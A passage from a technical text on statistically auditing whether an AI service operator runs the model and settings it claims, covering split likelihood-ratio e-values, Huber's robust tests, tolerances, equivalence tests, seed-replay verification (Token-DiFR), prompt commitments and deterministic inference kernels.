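Here m is the share of the log used for testing, d is the number of quantities the rival can fit, and p is the number of those that the honest set restricts. The size of the deviation, δ, is proportional to the length of the log. The frequencies of three tools have two free quantities, and the honest set still restricts one of them when the temperature is unknown, so d = 2 and p = 1. With an even split, the average reaches the threshold of 2 × ln 20, about 6, when δ is 18. The ordinary likelihood ratio test, which is valid in this regular case, has even odds of detecting the deviation when δ is 3.84. The split test therefore needs nearly five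 times as many decisions for roughly the same chance of detection.

Splitting the log evenly between fitting the rival and testing works well when the rival has few quantities to fit. When it has more, Strieder and Drton recommend using more of the log for fitting and less for testing. If the rival fits 50 quantities and the honest set restricts 49 of them, the formula gives a best testing share of about a quarter, which requires about a sixth fewer decisions than an even split.

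The split test compares more favorably with the classical test in irregular problems, where the ordinary threshold is unavailable. Shi and Drton prove that, for their mixture model, the split test can detect deviations that shrink at the same rate as those the classical test can detect.

The verdict can also depend on the random split, so two verifiers with the same log may disagree. Averaging the ratios from many splits reduces this dependence. The average of e-values is an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, so the threshold stays at 20. The simplest version swaps the two halves and averages the two ratios. In the example, both halves have 75 handovers, so the average is still 7.3. Choosing the split with the largest ratio would break the guarantee.

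The verifier can also randomise the threshold. Zhang and colleagues restate a known result that the test stays valid if the verifier draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and accuses when the ratio exceeds U/α. At the 5% level, a ratio of 7.3 then leads to an accusation 37% of the time. Randomising increases power, but the verifier would have to tell the operator that a random number had decided the case, and a dishonest verifier could redraw U until it got the answer it wanted. Randomisation seems better suited to deciding which operators to examine further. Takatsu does not consider averaging over splits or randomisation a cure for the underlying conservativeness.

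### An unknown system prompt

The maximum likelihood is easy to find when the unknown setting is a temperature, because temperature is a single number and its likelihood has one peak. When the setting is a system prompt, the denominator must be at least the maximum likelihood over every prompt an honest operator could have written. That maximum is hard to find because Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10²⁵⁵ strings of fifty tokens, and a small change in wording can change the likelihood unpredictably.

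Suppose the verifier tries a thousand prompts and uses the best one. If the operator's real prompt fits the log better than all of them, the denominator is too small and the ratio exaggerates the evidence. If the best prompt found falls short of the real one by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the shortfall over a 300-token reply is 3 nats, which inflates the ratio by a factor of 20. A rival that predicts as well as the real prompt would then reach the accusation threshold after one typical reply. Such a rival is plausible because the verifier fits it to the same operator's earlier replies.

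An automated search doesn't guarantee a valid denominator. The verifier could replace the prompt's tokens with arbitrary numerical vectors and adjust them by gradient methods to maximize the likelihood. Every real prompt of the same length corresponds to some choice of vectors, so the true maximum over vectors would be a valid denominator. But gradient methods may stop at a local peak, where the likelihood can be lower than under the operator's prompt.

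A denominator of 1 is always safe because no likelihood can exceed 1, but then the ratio can't exceed 1 either, so the test can never lead to an accusation. If prompts can be of any length, the true maximum may be close to 1, because one possible prompt contains the whole log and an instruction to recite it. A limit on prompt length rules this out for long logs, but it doesn't help the verifier find the maximum among the remaining prompts.

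As a compromise, the verifier can average the likelihood over plausible prompts, weighted by how common each is likely to be. The average is easier to estimate than the maximum, but it limits false accusations only on average across honest operators. Suppose the verifier gives 99% of the weight to a prompt with a 10% handover rate and 1% to a prompt with a 12% rate. If the operator uses the second prompt, the average may be as little as a hundredth of the likelihood under its real configuration, so the ratio can approach 100. If the rival's handover rate is close to 12%, the ratio typically passes 20 after about 1,500 test decisions. The verifier may then accuse nearly every operator with the rarer prompt and still have an average false accusation rate near 1%. To protect a prompt with weight w, it would have to raise the threshold to 20/w, which is 2,000 for the rarer prompt.

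The method works better if the verifier can describe the effects of the prompt instead of its wording. If the parties agree that no honest prompt moves the handover rate outside 8–12%, the verifier can maximise over that range instead of searching for a prompt. The guarantee then depends on the agreed range being correct.

### When no honest configuration fits exactly

Like any other e-value, the split ratio loses its guarantee if the operator's real configuration is outside the honest set. Suppose an honest operator hands over 12.5% of cases, but the agreed range ends at 12%. The evidence against it grows by 0.00012 nats per decision, and a typical log reaches the threshold after roughly 50,000 decisions, half of them used for testing. The largest-p-value rule has a 50% chance of flagging the same operator after about 11,000 decisions.

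Wasserman and colleagues prove an exception for convex families, which contain every mixture of their members. Suppose the verifier chooses its rival from all mixtures of the listed honest configurations and the suspected substitutes. Even if an operator runs something outside this family, the verifier accuses it at most 5% of the time, provided that the closest member by KL divergence is a mixture of honest configurations alone and the denominator covers all such mixtures. This protects operators whose oddities don't resemble a substitute. It doesn't protect an honest operator with a 13% handover rate when the suspected substitute's rate is 15%, because a mixture of the 12% configuration and the substitute fits that operator exactly.

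Without convexity, the guarantee can fail even in simple cases. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) considers a coin that lands heads very slightly more than half the time and a model that allows only 25% or 75%, of which 75% is closer to the truth. In long samples, each half of the data favours 25% about half the time. When both halves do, the method wrongly rules out 75%, which happens in about a quarter of samples. An operator that divides its customers between two listed prompts can cause the same failure.

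In a second example from Park and colleagues, an event is so rare that it probably won't appear in the sample, and the model allows it a probability of either zero or one half. One half is closer to the truth in KL divergence, because the divergence is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to an event that can happen. For a verifier, a single token that crosses a cutoff because of rounding would likewise give an otherwise excellent configuration a likelihood of zero.

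The remedy is to compare candidates in pairs, using a more stable measure of closeness such as total variation distance. The method discards a configuration only when its rival fits the data significantly better by that measure. Under weak conditions, the remaining configurations include the closest one with at least the stated probability, exactly or approximately depending on the measure. For an audit, this identifies which honest configurations best describe the operator, but even the best of them may be far from what the operator runs. The verifier still has to decide how large a difference would justify an accusation.

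## Allowing a tolerance when the honest configurations cannot be listed

A verifier that can't list every honest prompt can agree on a tolerance ε, the amount of difference it will ignore. The null hypothesis is then that the outputs follow some distribution within distance ε of the reference, rather than the reference itself. The verifier needs to know how far an honest prompt can shift the distribution of the outcomes it counts, but not what the operator's prompt contains.

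Take the verifier whose copy hands over 10% of cases, and suppose it suspects a substitute that hands over 20%. If it tests 20% against exactly 10%, each handover multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2 and each other decision multiplies it by 0.889. For the honest operator with a 12% rate, the expected factor per decision is

0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.889 ≈ 1.022

After 100 decisions the expected ratio is 9, so the 5% guarantee no longer holds, even though the ratio shrinks in a typical log from this operator. If the verifier checks after every decision, the ratio eventually reaches 20 for between 14% and 20% of such operators.

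### Huber's test

In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber worked out the best test between two distributions when each is only approximately right. He considered two ways in which the true distribution Q might depart from a model P:

- Contamination: Q = (1 − ε)P + εH, where H can be any distribution. Most outputs follow the model exactly and a share ε can come from anywhere.
- Total variation: Q can be any distribution within total variation distance ε of P.

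The total variation neighbourhood contains the contamination neighbourhood. With a reference rate of 10% and ε = 0.02, contamination allows handover rates from 9.8% to 11.8%, while total variation allows 8% to 12%. The honest operator at 12% is therefore only in the total variation neighbourhood.

Huber put a neighbourhood around the rival distribution as well, and looked for the least favourable pair, the two distributions, one from each neighbourhood, that are hardest to tell apart. For handovers with a tolerance of two points on both sides, these are 12% and 18%. A likelihood ratio test between them falsely accuses most often at 12% and misses the most deviations at 18%, so a verifier that controls both error rates for this pair controls them throughout both neighbourhoods. The tolerance has to be less than five points here, which is half the total variation distance between the reference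 and the rival. Otherwise the neighbourhoods overlap and some distributions count as both honest and dishonest.

When there are more than two outcomes, the ratio between the least favourable distributions is the original likelihood ratio with its extremes clipped:

factor(x) = max(c′, min(c″, P₁(x)/P₀(x)))

Here P₀ is the reference and P₁ the rival. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, restate Huber's equations for the limits. For total variation, the upper limit c″ solves

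Σ [P₁(x) − c″P₀(x)] = ε(1 + c″)

where the sum runs over the outcomes whose original ratio exceeds c″. A similar equation gives c′.

Suppose the substitute also cancels orders once in 1,000 decisions, as in the earlier example. Without a tolerance, one cancellation would multiply the evidence by 100. With ε = 0.02, the upper limit on that factor is 1.51, so a cancellation counts for no more than a handover.

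The tolerance lets an honest operator cancel orders in up to 2% of cases, so a cancellation is no longer strong evidence of which model is running. Clipping is the best response to the worst case, in which an honest operator's extra two percentage points of probability all fall on the outcomes that look most incriminating.

### An e-value with a tolerance

Huber's version stops when the evidence crosses either of two limits, but he didn't explain how to set them for a chosen false accusation rate. Saha and Ramdas turn the clipped ratio into an e-value by dividing it by the largest average it could have under any honest distribution:

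E(x) = factor(x) / (m + ε(c″ − c′))

where m is the average of the factor under the reference. The denominator works because the factor always lies between c′ and c″, and changing the distribution by at most ε in total variation can't change the average of such a quantity by more than ε(c″ − c′). The expected value of E is therefore at most 1 for every distribution within the tolerance. For the handover pair the denominator is exactly 1, and the verifier can use the ratio of 18% to 12% directly.

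| | 20% against exactly 10% | 18% against 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for a handover | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factor for any other decision | 0.889 | 0.932 |
| Expected factor at an honest 10% rate | 1 | 0.989 |
| Expected factor at an honest 12% rate | 1.022 | 1 |
| Decisions needed to reach 20 at a 20% rate | about 67 | about 120 |

The verifier needs almost twice as many decisions to catch the substitute, but the false accusation rate is at most 5% for every handover rate up to 12%.

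Saha and Ramdas prove that the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks a new distribution before each observation, with full knowledge of the past, as long as each distribution stays within ε of the reference. The guarantee therefore covers an honest operator whose behavior changes within that tolerance, for example because it rewrites its prompt every week or because its rounding errors vary with server load.

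Their theorem assumes a fixed reference, but an agent's next action depends on the conversation so far. The same argument applies one step at a time if the verifier recomputes the two distributions and the clipping limits for each history. When the reference and the rival are within 2ε of each other at a step, the verifier sets that step's factor to 1 and gains no evidence from it. The honest operator must then stay within ε of the reference at every step, which is a much stronger condition than having a similar handover rate overall.

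A tolerance can also be combined with a list of honest configurations. Saha and Ramdas extend the test to nulls with many members, each surrounded by its own neighbourhood. They tested their methods in simulations, not on language models. A simpler option is to compute the clipped e-value against each listed configuration and keep the smallest.

### Choosing the tolerance

The verifier should set ε from its measurements of honest variation, no lower than the largest distance any plausible prompt produced. The five prompts with handover rates of 8% to 12% would give ε = 0.02, though an untried prompt could produce a larger distance.

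The verifier can't estimate the tolerance ε from the accused operator's log. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that nobody can estimate the share of contaminated data if the contamination can take any form. Choosing ε to give decent power with the existing log would protect honest operators only by luck, because the log's length has nothing to do with how much they vary.

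Setting ε slightly too low can make a test almost useless. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions for which the two error probabilities of such a test add up to nearly 1 in large samples. The handover example is less sensitive to this error because the rival is far from the honest policy. If the honest rate is really 12.5%, the evidence for an accusation still tends to shrink, and it tends to grow only if the rate is above 14.8%. However, the 5% guarantee holds only for rates up to 12%.

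Setting the tolerance ε too high can make the test far slower. Suppose the claimed agent chooses equally between a refund and an order lookup and never produces a malformed tool call. The substitute issues refunds 49% of the time, looks up orders 50.8% of the time and produces malformed calls 0.2% of the time. The malformed calls are by far the best evidence. A tolerance of 0.05 percentage points raises the number of decisions needed roughly sixfold. A tolerance of 0.1 points raises it about thirtyfold, because an honest agent and the substitute could then produce malformed calls equally often. These figures come from the formula that Vallinayagam and colleagues use, which ignores constant factors.

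#### Tolerances per token

A verifier that scores text might allow a small difference at each token, but these differences compound. If two policies agree on each token with probability 0.999, they agree on a 400-token reply with probability 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67%. A tolerance of 0.001 per token therefore permits a distance of about 0.33 between the distributions of whole replies. To keep that distance within 0.02, the verifier would have to limit the tolerance to about 0.00005 per token.

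Rounding alone can cause differences larger than such a limit. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, two honest runs of one model gave probabilities that differed by about three percentage points at a token where the leading choices were nearly tied. But if the test allows a difference of 0.03 at every token, two policies can stay within that tolerance and still produce almost entirely different replies.

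Differences compound across an agent's actions in the same way. With a tolerance of 0.02 on each of 20 tool calls, the distributions of whole conversations can again be about 0.33 apart. The verifier should therefore measure honest variation and set the tolerance in the same unit it tests, whether that is a tool call, a reply or a conversation.

#### System prompts shift every reply

The contamination model suits occasional faults, such as a server that returns a garbled reply once in a thousand requests. A system prompt, by contrast, is present for every request. If the operator's prompt tells the agent to sign each message with the shop's name, nearly every reply contains text that the reference would almost never produce. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then close to 1, so no useful tolerance covers it.

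The handover rate may not move at all under the same prompt. A tolerance therefore works best on a coarse outcome that honest prompts hardly affect. The mathematics doesn't depend on why the rate moved. A shift from 10% to 12% is within a two-point tolerance whether the prompt nudged every decision or a fault forced a handover in one case out of 45.

### What a tolerance hides

Suppose the operator sends a share ρ of its requests, chosen at random, to a substitute with distribution R. The outputs then follow (1 − ρ)P + ρR, and their distance from the reference is

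ρ × TV(P, R) ≤ ρ

With a tolerance of ε, the null hypothesis includes every operator that substitutes a share of at most ε. Any test with a 5% false accusation rate under this null can therefore flag such an operator at most 5% of the time, however long the log is and whatever statistic the test uses.

The share of requests that an operator can secretly send to a substitute model is often much larger than ε, because the substitute usually resembles the claimed model. In the handover example, the two models' handover rates differ by only ten points, so a tolerance of two points hides substitution in 20% of requests. An operator that knows the tolerance can hide more. If it gives the genuine model a prompt with an 8% handover rate, it can send a third of its requests to the substitute, which has a 20% rate, and the overall rate will be exactly 12%, the highest the tolerance allows.

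Measuring other outcomes besides handovers makes the substitute easier to distinguish, but honest operators may also differ more on the new measurements. The verifier wants an outcome on which the models differ much more than honest prompts do. For example, if the models are 50 points apart and honest prompts stay within one point, a tolerance of one point would let only 2% substitution go undetected.

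A total variation neighbourhood also ignores the direction of a change. It treats a slight shift in every reply and a few very odd replies as equally acceptable if the distances are the same. *API-TAIL* relies on this difference, so a verifier that uses only a single number ε loses information that it could use with a list of configurations.

### Testing without a named substitute

Huber's test needs a rival distribution, but often the verifier only wants to know whether the operator is more than ε from the reference in any direction. Testing for this is called tolerant testing. Kania and colleagues point out that Huber's theory doesn't cover it, because the alternatives surround the null instead of forming a separate neighbourhood.

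With only two outcomes, tolerant testing is the same as testing the range from 8% to 12%. With many outcomes, adding a tolerance can require many more decisions. Kania and colleagues report rates that Canonne and colleagues derived in 2022 for the gap between the tolerance ε and the smallest distance that a test can reliably detect. If the verifier wants to detect operators whose distance exceeds the tolerance by ten percentage points, the rates give the following numbers of decisions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

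| Tolerance | 6 possible outcomes | 10,000 possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 10,000 |
| 5 points | 250 | 250,000 |
| 10 points | 600 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers are useful only for comparison. With d outcomes, an exact test needs a number of decisions proportional to √d, while a test with a large tolerance needs a number proportional to d, because it has to estimate the distance. With n decisions, a tolerance ε below roughly 1/√n, or about three percentage points for 1,000 decisions, requires almost no extra decisions. A verifier that sorts tool calls into half a dozen outcomes can therefore collect enough decisions to use a large tolerance, but one that treats thousands of distinct replies as separate outcomes probably can't.

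The tolerance a test can allow without losing performance also depends on its statistic. In a simplified model with normally distributed noise, Kania and colleagues compare a test that adds up squared deviations, as chi-squared tests do, with one that adds up absolute deviations. The two are equally good when there is no tolerance, but with d measurements, the second keeps its performance up to a tolerance about d^(1/4) times as large, or about ten times for 10,000 measurements.

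#### Kernel distances

Verifiers can also put a tolerance on maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Gao and colleagues used to compare sets of answers. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes earlier work on such robust kernel tests, whose null hypothesis is that the distance is at most θ. If that hypothesis is true, then by the triangle inequality, the distance from the operator's sample to the reference is at most θ plus the distance from the sample to the operator's own distribution. In one simple version of the test, the verifier estimates how large this second distance gets by chance and flags the operator only if the observed distance exceeds θ by more than that estimate.

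This suits text, since a kernel can score partly matching answers as partly similar. But θ doesn't correspond directly to a share of substituted requests. The formula that Gao and colleagues use gives a squared distance, so if an operator substitutes 10% of its requests, the squared distance is only 1% of what it would be for complete substitution.

This can be misleading. For the three-tool agent, the squared distance between T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 is 0.017. The substitute from the earlier example issues refunds as often as the agent at T = 0.7 but escalates far more, and its squared distance from that agent is 0.020. A tolerance just wide enough to allow T = 1.0 would therefore also allow an operator to send 92% of its requests to the substitute.

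#### Learning the alternative from the log

*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives a sequential test of a total variation neighbourhood against everything outside it. Before each observation, the test estimates the operator's distribution from the past counts, adding one to each count so that no estimated probability is zero. It then finds the distribution within the tolerance closest to this estimate in KL divergence. The next factor is the estimated probability of the new outcome divided by its probability under that closest honest distribution. This factor is again a clipped likelihood ratio, and it equals 1 if the estimate is within the tolerance.

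The simulation used a process with four outcomes, each with probability 25% under the reference, and a tolerance of five percentage points. On average, the new test took 98 observations to reach 20. Huber's approach, with the least favourable pair for a named rival, took 195, and an ideal test that uses the true distribution took 53. The comparison favours the new test because the true distribution was easier to detect than the worst case Huber's pair is designed for.

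The gain would be small for handovers. At a true rate of 20%, even the ideal test needs about 116 decisions, compared with about 120 for the 18%-to-12% ratio, and the new test also needs some decisions to learn the rate. However, it would detect an agent that hands over only 3% of cases, which the other test can never flag. The number of decisions needed for learning grows with the number of outcomes, so this method also works better with a coarse classification.

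The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But each factor has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution within the tolerance, so the argument for operators that change over time should also apply here.

### Making the operator prove that it is close

If none of these tests flags the operator, the log may just be too short to show a deviation. A buyer that wants positive evidence of good behaviour can use an equivalence test, which swaps the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the operator differs from the reference by at least a margin θ, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than θ. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, which does not pass if there is too little data. Drug regulators have long faced a similar question when a manufacturer wants to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing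 one.

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. If the reference handover rate is 10% and the margin is three percentage points, the operator passes when the tests on the log reject both a rate of 7% or lower and a rate of 13% or higher, each at the 5% level. The table gives the operator's chance of passing, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Decisions | True rate 10% | True rate 12% |
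|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 23% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 92% |

No result can pass with 100 decisions, because they are too few to rule out both 7% and 13%. The operator at 12% is inside the margin but would need a very long log to show it. The test limits the chance of wrongly passing an operator outside the margin, so failing it is not evidence of substitution.

Liu and Gandy build equivalence tests for whole distributions from kernel distances. Versions that rely on a normal approximation can too often pass distributions that are outside the margin, especially when the margin is small. Their bootstrap versions, which estimate chance variation by resampling the data, control this error better but have less power. They also propose choosing θ as the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power. This is a poor rule for an audit, because a shorter log would lead to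 a wider margin, so the operator could benefit from supplying less data.

### Comparing the claimed model with a named substitute

When the verifier has a particular substitute in mind and can run it, it can avoid choosing ε by asking which of the two models the output resembles more. Chen and colleagues analyse a test of this kind, the Scheffé test:

1. Find the event A on which the two models differ most, which consists of all outcomes that are more likely under the claimed model P₀ than under the substitute P₁.
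2. Measure how often A happens in the log.
3. Decide for the model whose probability of A is closer to that frequency.

In the handover example, we decide in favor of the substitute if the agent hands over more than 15% of cases. With 1,000 decisions, an honest operator with a true handover rate of 12% exceeds that limit only about 0.2% of the time. Each decision counts for or against A, so a single strange output can't dominate the result.

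The test doesn't use ε, but its guarantee does. When up to a share ε of the outputs can come from anywhere, Chen and colleagues prove that the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most

4 exp(−n(TV(P₀, P₁) − 2ε)²/2)

provided that the models are more than 2ε apart. With a distance of ten points and ε = 0.02, the bound is 66% for 1,000 decisions and 0.05% for 5,000. It is very cautious here, as the 0.2% shows.

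An honest operator is likely to fail the test if its configuration moves the agent's behavior more than halfway toward the substitute's. Suppose the prompt includes "when in doubt, escalate" and the genuine model hands over 16% of cases. That is closer to the substitute's 20% than to the 10% expected of the genuine model, so the operator fails in about 81% of logs with 1,000 decisions, and more often in longer logs. The verifier can reduce this risk by choosing an outcome that the prompt is unlikely to affect, but can't rule it out without knowing the prompt.

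The relative test also misses a lot of cheating. An operator whose genuine model matches the reference can send just under half of its requests to the named substitute and still pass, because its behaviour remains closer to the claimed model. It can also pass while sending every request to a different substitute that hands over 11% of cases. If the named substitute fits the log better than the verifier's copy of the claimed model, the verifier learns only how the two compare, and both may fit poorly.

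## Narrowing the unknowns with shared seeds, disclosed settings and trusted hardware

A tolerance wide enough to protect honest operators also leaves room for dishonest ones to substitute a different policy. If the operator cooperates, the verifier can reduce its uncertainty instead of widening the tolerance. A shared random seed removes sampling randomness, disclosure reveals hidden settings, and deterministic software removes rounding differences. Trusted hardware can show which program produced the answers.

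### Replaying the random draws

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for a verifier that has the model's weights, the full context and the seed. vLLM and most other modern serving software draw tokens by the Gumbel-Max method. The software uses the seed to generate a random number gᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, following a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and computes

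zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T the temperature. It then outputs the token with the highest z. Over many seeds, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability, but for a known seed the verifier can work out the winner.

1. The verifier feeds the context and the operator's whole reply through its own copy in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply.
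2. At each position, it regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token v with the highest z.
3. It scores the operator's token c by the gap z(v) − z(c), which is zero if the two tokens match.
4. It clips the score at a maximum. Otherwise a token that the verifier's top-k or top-p cutoff excludes would score infinity.
5. It averages the scores over many tokens and flags the operator if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from replies generated by a pool of deployments that the verifier accepts as honest.

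Suppose the three-tool agent runs at T = 0.7, and the seed gives noise of −0.5 for "refund", 0.9 for "look up order" and 0.3 for "escalate". With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the values of z are 1.65, 1.63 and 0.21, so the verifier expects a refund. If the logged action is a lookup, the score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it is an escalation, the score is 1.44. An honest agent escalates 4.4% of the time here, so without the seed the verifier could not distinguish this escalation from an honest one.

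Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, about 99% of tokens matched between the verifier and every accepted deployment. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate fell to 97% when the operator used an A100 GPU and the verifier used an H200, which is below the paper's headline figure of over 98%.

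The table shows AUC values for this larger model with a pool of honest deployments on both GPU types. AUC is the probability that a random batch from the deviating operator scores higher than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
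| 8-bit cache of earlier computations | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was already above 0.999. It was 0.977 when restricted to thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, so a cautious verifier would want closer to 1,000 tokens.

The mixed pool of machines makes the temperature error so hard to find. When the operator and the verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation the researchers tried. Mixing the machines made little difference on the two smaller models.

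The choice of pool can also decide whether compression counts as honest. An honest deployment of the larger model on Hugging Face's library scored 0.06 on average, slightly more than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights, not counting tokens excluded by a cutoff. Karvonen and colleagues removed the Hugging Face runs from the main pool because they considered such differences too large to accept as noise, though they add that users must decide which differences to accept. An operator who really uses that library could therefore fail a test calibrated on the smaller pool.

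### Setting the threshold from honest batches

Conformal prediction sets the threshold without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses it to raise alarms when a robot is about to fail. The method compares a new episode's highest score with the highest score from each earlier successful episode. If the new episode is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs, so the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level.

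A verifier with 99 honest batches could flag the operator only if the operator's batch scores higher than all of them, which gives a false accusation rate of at most 1%. Each batch can be a whole conversation, so the steps within a batch may depend on each other.

But the guarantee is an average over the pool. Suppose ten of the 99 batches come from A100s and the rest from H200s, and the A100 batches always score higher. An honest operator with an A100 then has the highest score with probability 1/11, or 9%, while an honest operator with an H200 never does. The verifier can protect both by collecting 99 batches from each GPU type and flagging an operator only if its score exceeds all 198, which is equivalent to the largest-p-value rule. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) also treats a mismatch between the calibrated and deployed configurations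 as a separate case, because the standard guarantee may not hold there.

### A shared seed exposes a wrong reference sooner

Sampling noise hides both deviations and the verifier's mistakes. Once a shared seed removes the noise, an honest operator whose prompt or temperature differs from the reference fails the test much sooner.

Suppose rounding alone makes the verifier and an honest operator disagree on at most 0.5% of decisions. If the operator's distribution differs from the reference by some total variation distance, the two must disagree on at least that fraction of decisions, whatever the seed. The table compares how many decisions the verifier typically needs for a likelihood ratio to reach 20 when it counts outcomes and when it counts disagreements under a shared seed.

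| Difference from the reference | Disagreements | Decisions needed, counting outcomes | Decisions needed, counting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt raises handovers from 10% to 12% | 2% | 1,400 | 230 |
| Honest operator samples at T = 1.0, reference at T = 0.7 | 11% | 90 | 12 |
| Substitute hands over 15% instead of 10% | 5% | 245 | 42 |

Sharing the seed speeds up all three accusations, but only the last is correct. These disagreement rates are also the lowest possible. A real prompt or substitute would probably raise handovers in some cases and lower them in others, so the two sides would disagree more often than the overall rates suggest.

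Token-DiFR's average score is less sensitive to temperature than a count of disagreements is. With the noise from the earlier example, an agent at T = 1.0 chooses the lookup (1.9 against 1.5 for the refund), and a verifier who assumes T = 0.7 gives that choice a score of only 0.02. Small temperature errors mostly change the outcome of near-ties, which explains the weak result for T = 1.1. A missing system prompt is likely to be worse because it can change the logits at every position.

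#### Five Llama providers

Karvonen and colleagues encountered this problem when they audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They requested greedy decoding, which removes the noise term and the need to share a seed. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each service on the same 2,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with those of four local versions: 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache.

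Groq scored between the 16-bit version and the one with the 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised precision. Silicon Flow, which advertises 8-bit precision, scored close to the 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers inspected Cerebras and DeepInfra by hand and found that both used an earlier Llama chat template with an older system prompt. They think this likely explains a substantial part of the divergence, though they didn't separate it from other causes.

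A verifier who took the highest scores as proof of cheaper weights might therefore have wrongly accused two providers whose scores came from an old template. A dishonest operator could also evade greedy audits by serving the genuine model only when a customer asks for temperature zero.

### What else a seed can and cannot do

An operator with compressed weights can adjust the temperature until its replies look as probable, on average, as those of the claimed model. Sharing seeds closes this loophole. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the adjustment made a test based on average log-probability little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR, which uses shared seeds, continued to detect the compression. They still recommend log-probabilities as a fallback when seeds can't be shared, although detecting some deviations, such as compression, then takes roughly five to ten times more samples.

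The operator must not be able to choose the seed after producing an answer. If a substitute model escalates, its operator could try seeds until the genuine model also escalates, which takes about 23 attempts on average at a probability of 4.4%. Matching a long reply this way would take far too many attempts, but tool calls are short. The shop can prevent this by sending its own seed with each request, which vLLM supports.

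#### Comparing internal activations

The same researchers also propose Activation-DiFR, which needs no shared sampling seed. As the operator's model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The operator multiplies them by a random matrix known to both sides and sends the resulting short list to the verifier. The verifier computes its own list the same way from its copy of the model and measures the distance between the two.

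This detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens. However, it shows only that someone ran the claimed model over the text. The operator could write the text with a different model and then run the claimed one over it to get the right activations. The operator would lose most of the savings from cheating, but a buyer who cares about the agent's decisions would still get decisions from the wrong model. Activations also depend on the context, so a hidden prompt would again make an honest operator fail the test.

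### Disclosing the prompt only in a dispute

Operators may have good reasons to keep a system prompt secret from customers and competitors. They can still use a cryptographic commitment to lock in its text in advance.

1. The operator writes a file with the weights' hash, system prompt, temperature, cutoffs, penalties, precision and software version. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
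2. It adds a long random number, computes the hash of the whole file and gives the hash to the shop. The random number stops the shop from guessing likely prompts and hashing each one to find a match.
3. If the shop later disputes the log, the operator gives the file to an arbiter, who checks the hash and replays the log with the disclosed settings.
4. The arbiter tells the shop the result without revealing the prompt.

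If the hash matches, the operator committed to this file earlier and didn't write a convenient prompt after seeing the accusation. The match doesn't prove that the agent ever used the file or that the prompt was acceptable. The arbiter has to judge whether it was acceptable against the agreed honest set. An operator that had secretly committed to fifty files could pick the one that fits best, so the shop should accept only one hash for each period, plus a new one before every change.

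Disclosing the prompt helps the shop by narrowing the null hypothesis. Suppose the shop's list allows honest handover rates of up to 12%, and the disclosed prompt gives 10%. With 1,000 decisions, the arbiter's power to detect a substitute with a 15% rate rises from 88% to 99.9%. If the prompt gives 12%, the power stays at 88%, but the operator no longer risks being falsely accused by a verifier who assumed 10%.

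An agent's context also includes memory and tool results, which can't be written to a file in advance. The operator would have to record them as they arrive and commit to each conversation's record at the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach for debugging, recording every input that could vary and repeating the rest of the program exactly. The model call may still vary on a hosted service, and some current models don't accept a temperature setting, so the tool reports how often the replayed actions match. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

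The arbiter also needs the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer trusts with the weights could carry out the replay.

### Deterministic software

Even with every setting disclosed, rounding still causes some disagreement between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025) attributes the nondeterminism of nearly all endpoints primarily to changes in server load, which change the batch size.

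Their solution is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers in the same order however many requests the server is processing. These kernels are GPU programs, unrelated to the kernel distances used to compare texts. Qwen3-8B ran deterministically on vLLM with the batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that both vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving system, have adopted the approach. SGLang's version builds directly on the original kernels, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

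Deterministic kernels are slower. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication. In *LLM-42*, Gond and colleagues object that every kernel needs a new implementation and that the overhead affects all requests, even those that don't need determinism. Their system instead generates tokens at normal speed, checks them against a deterministic run and rolls back if they differ.

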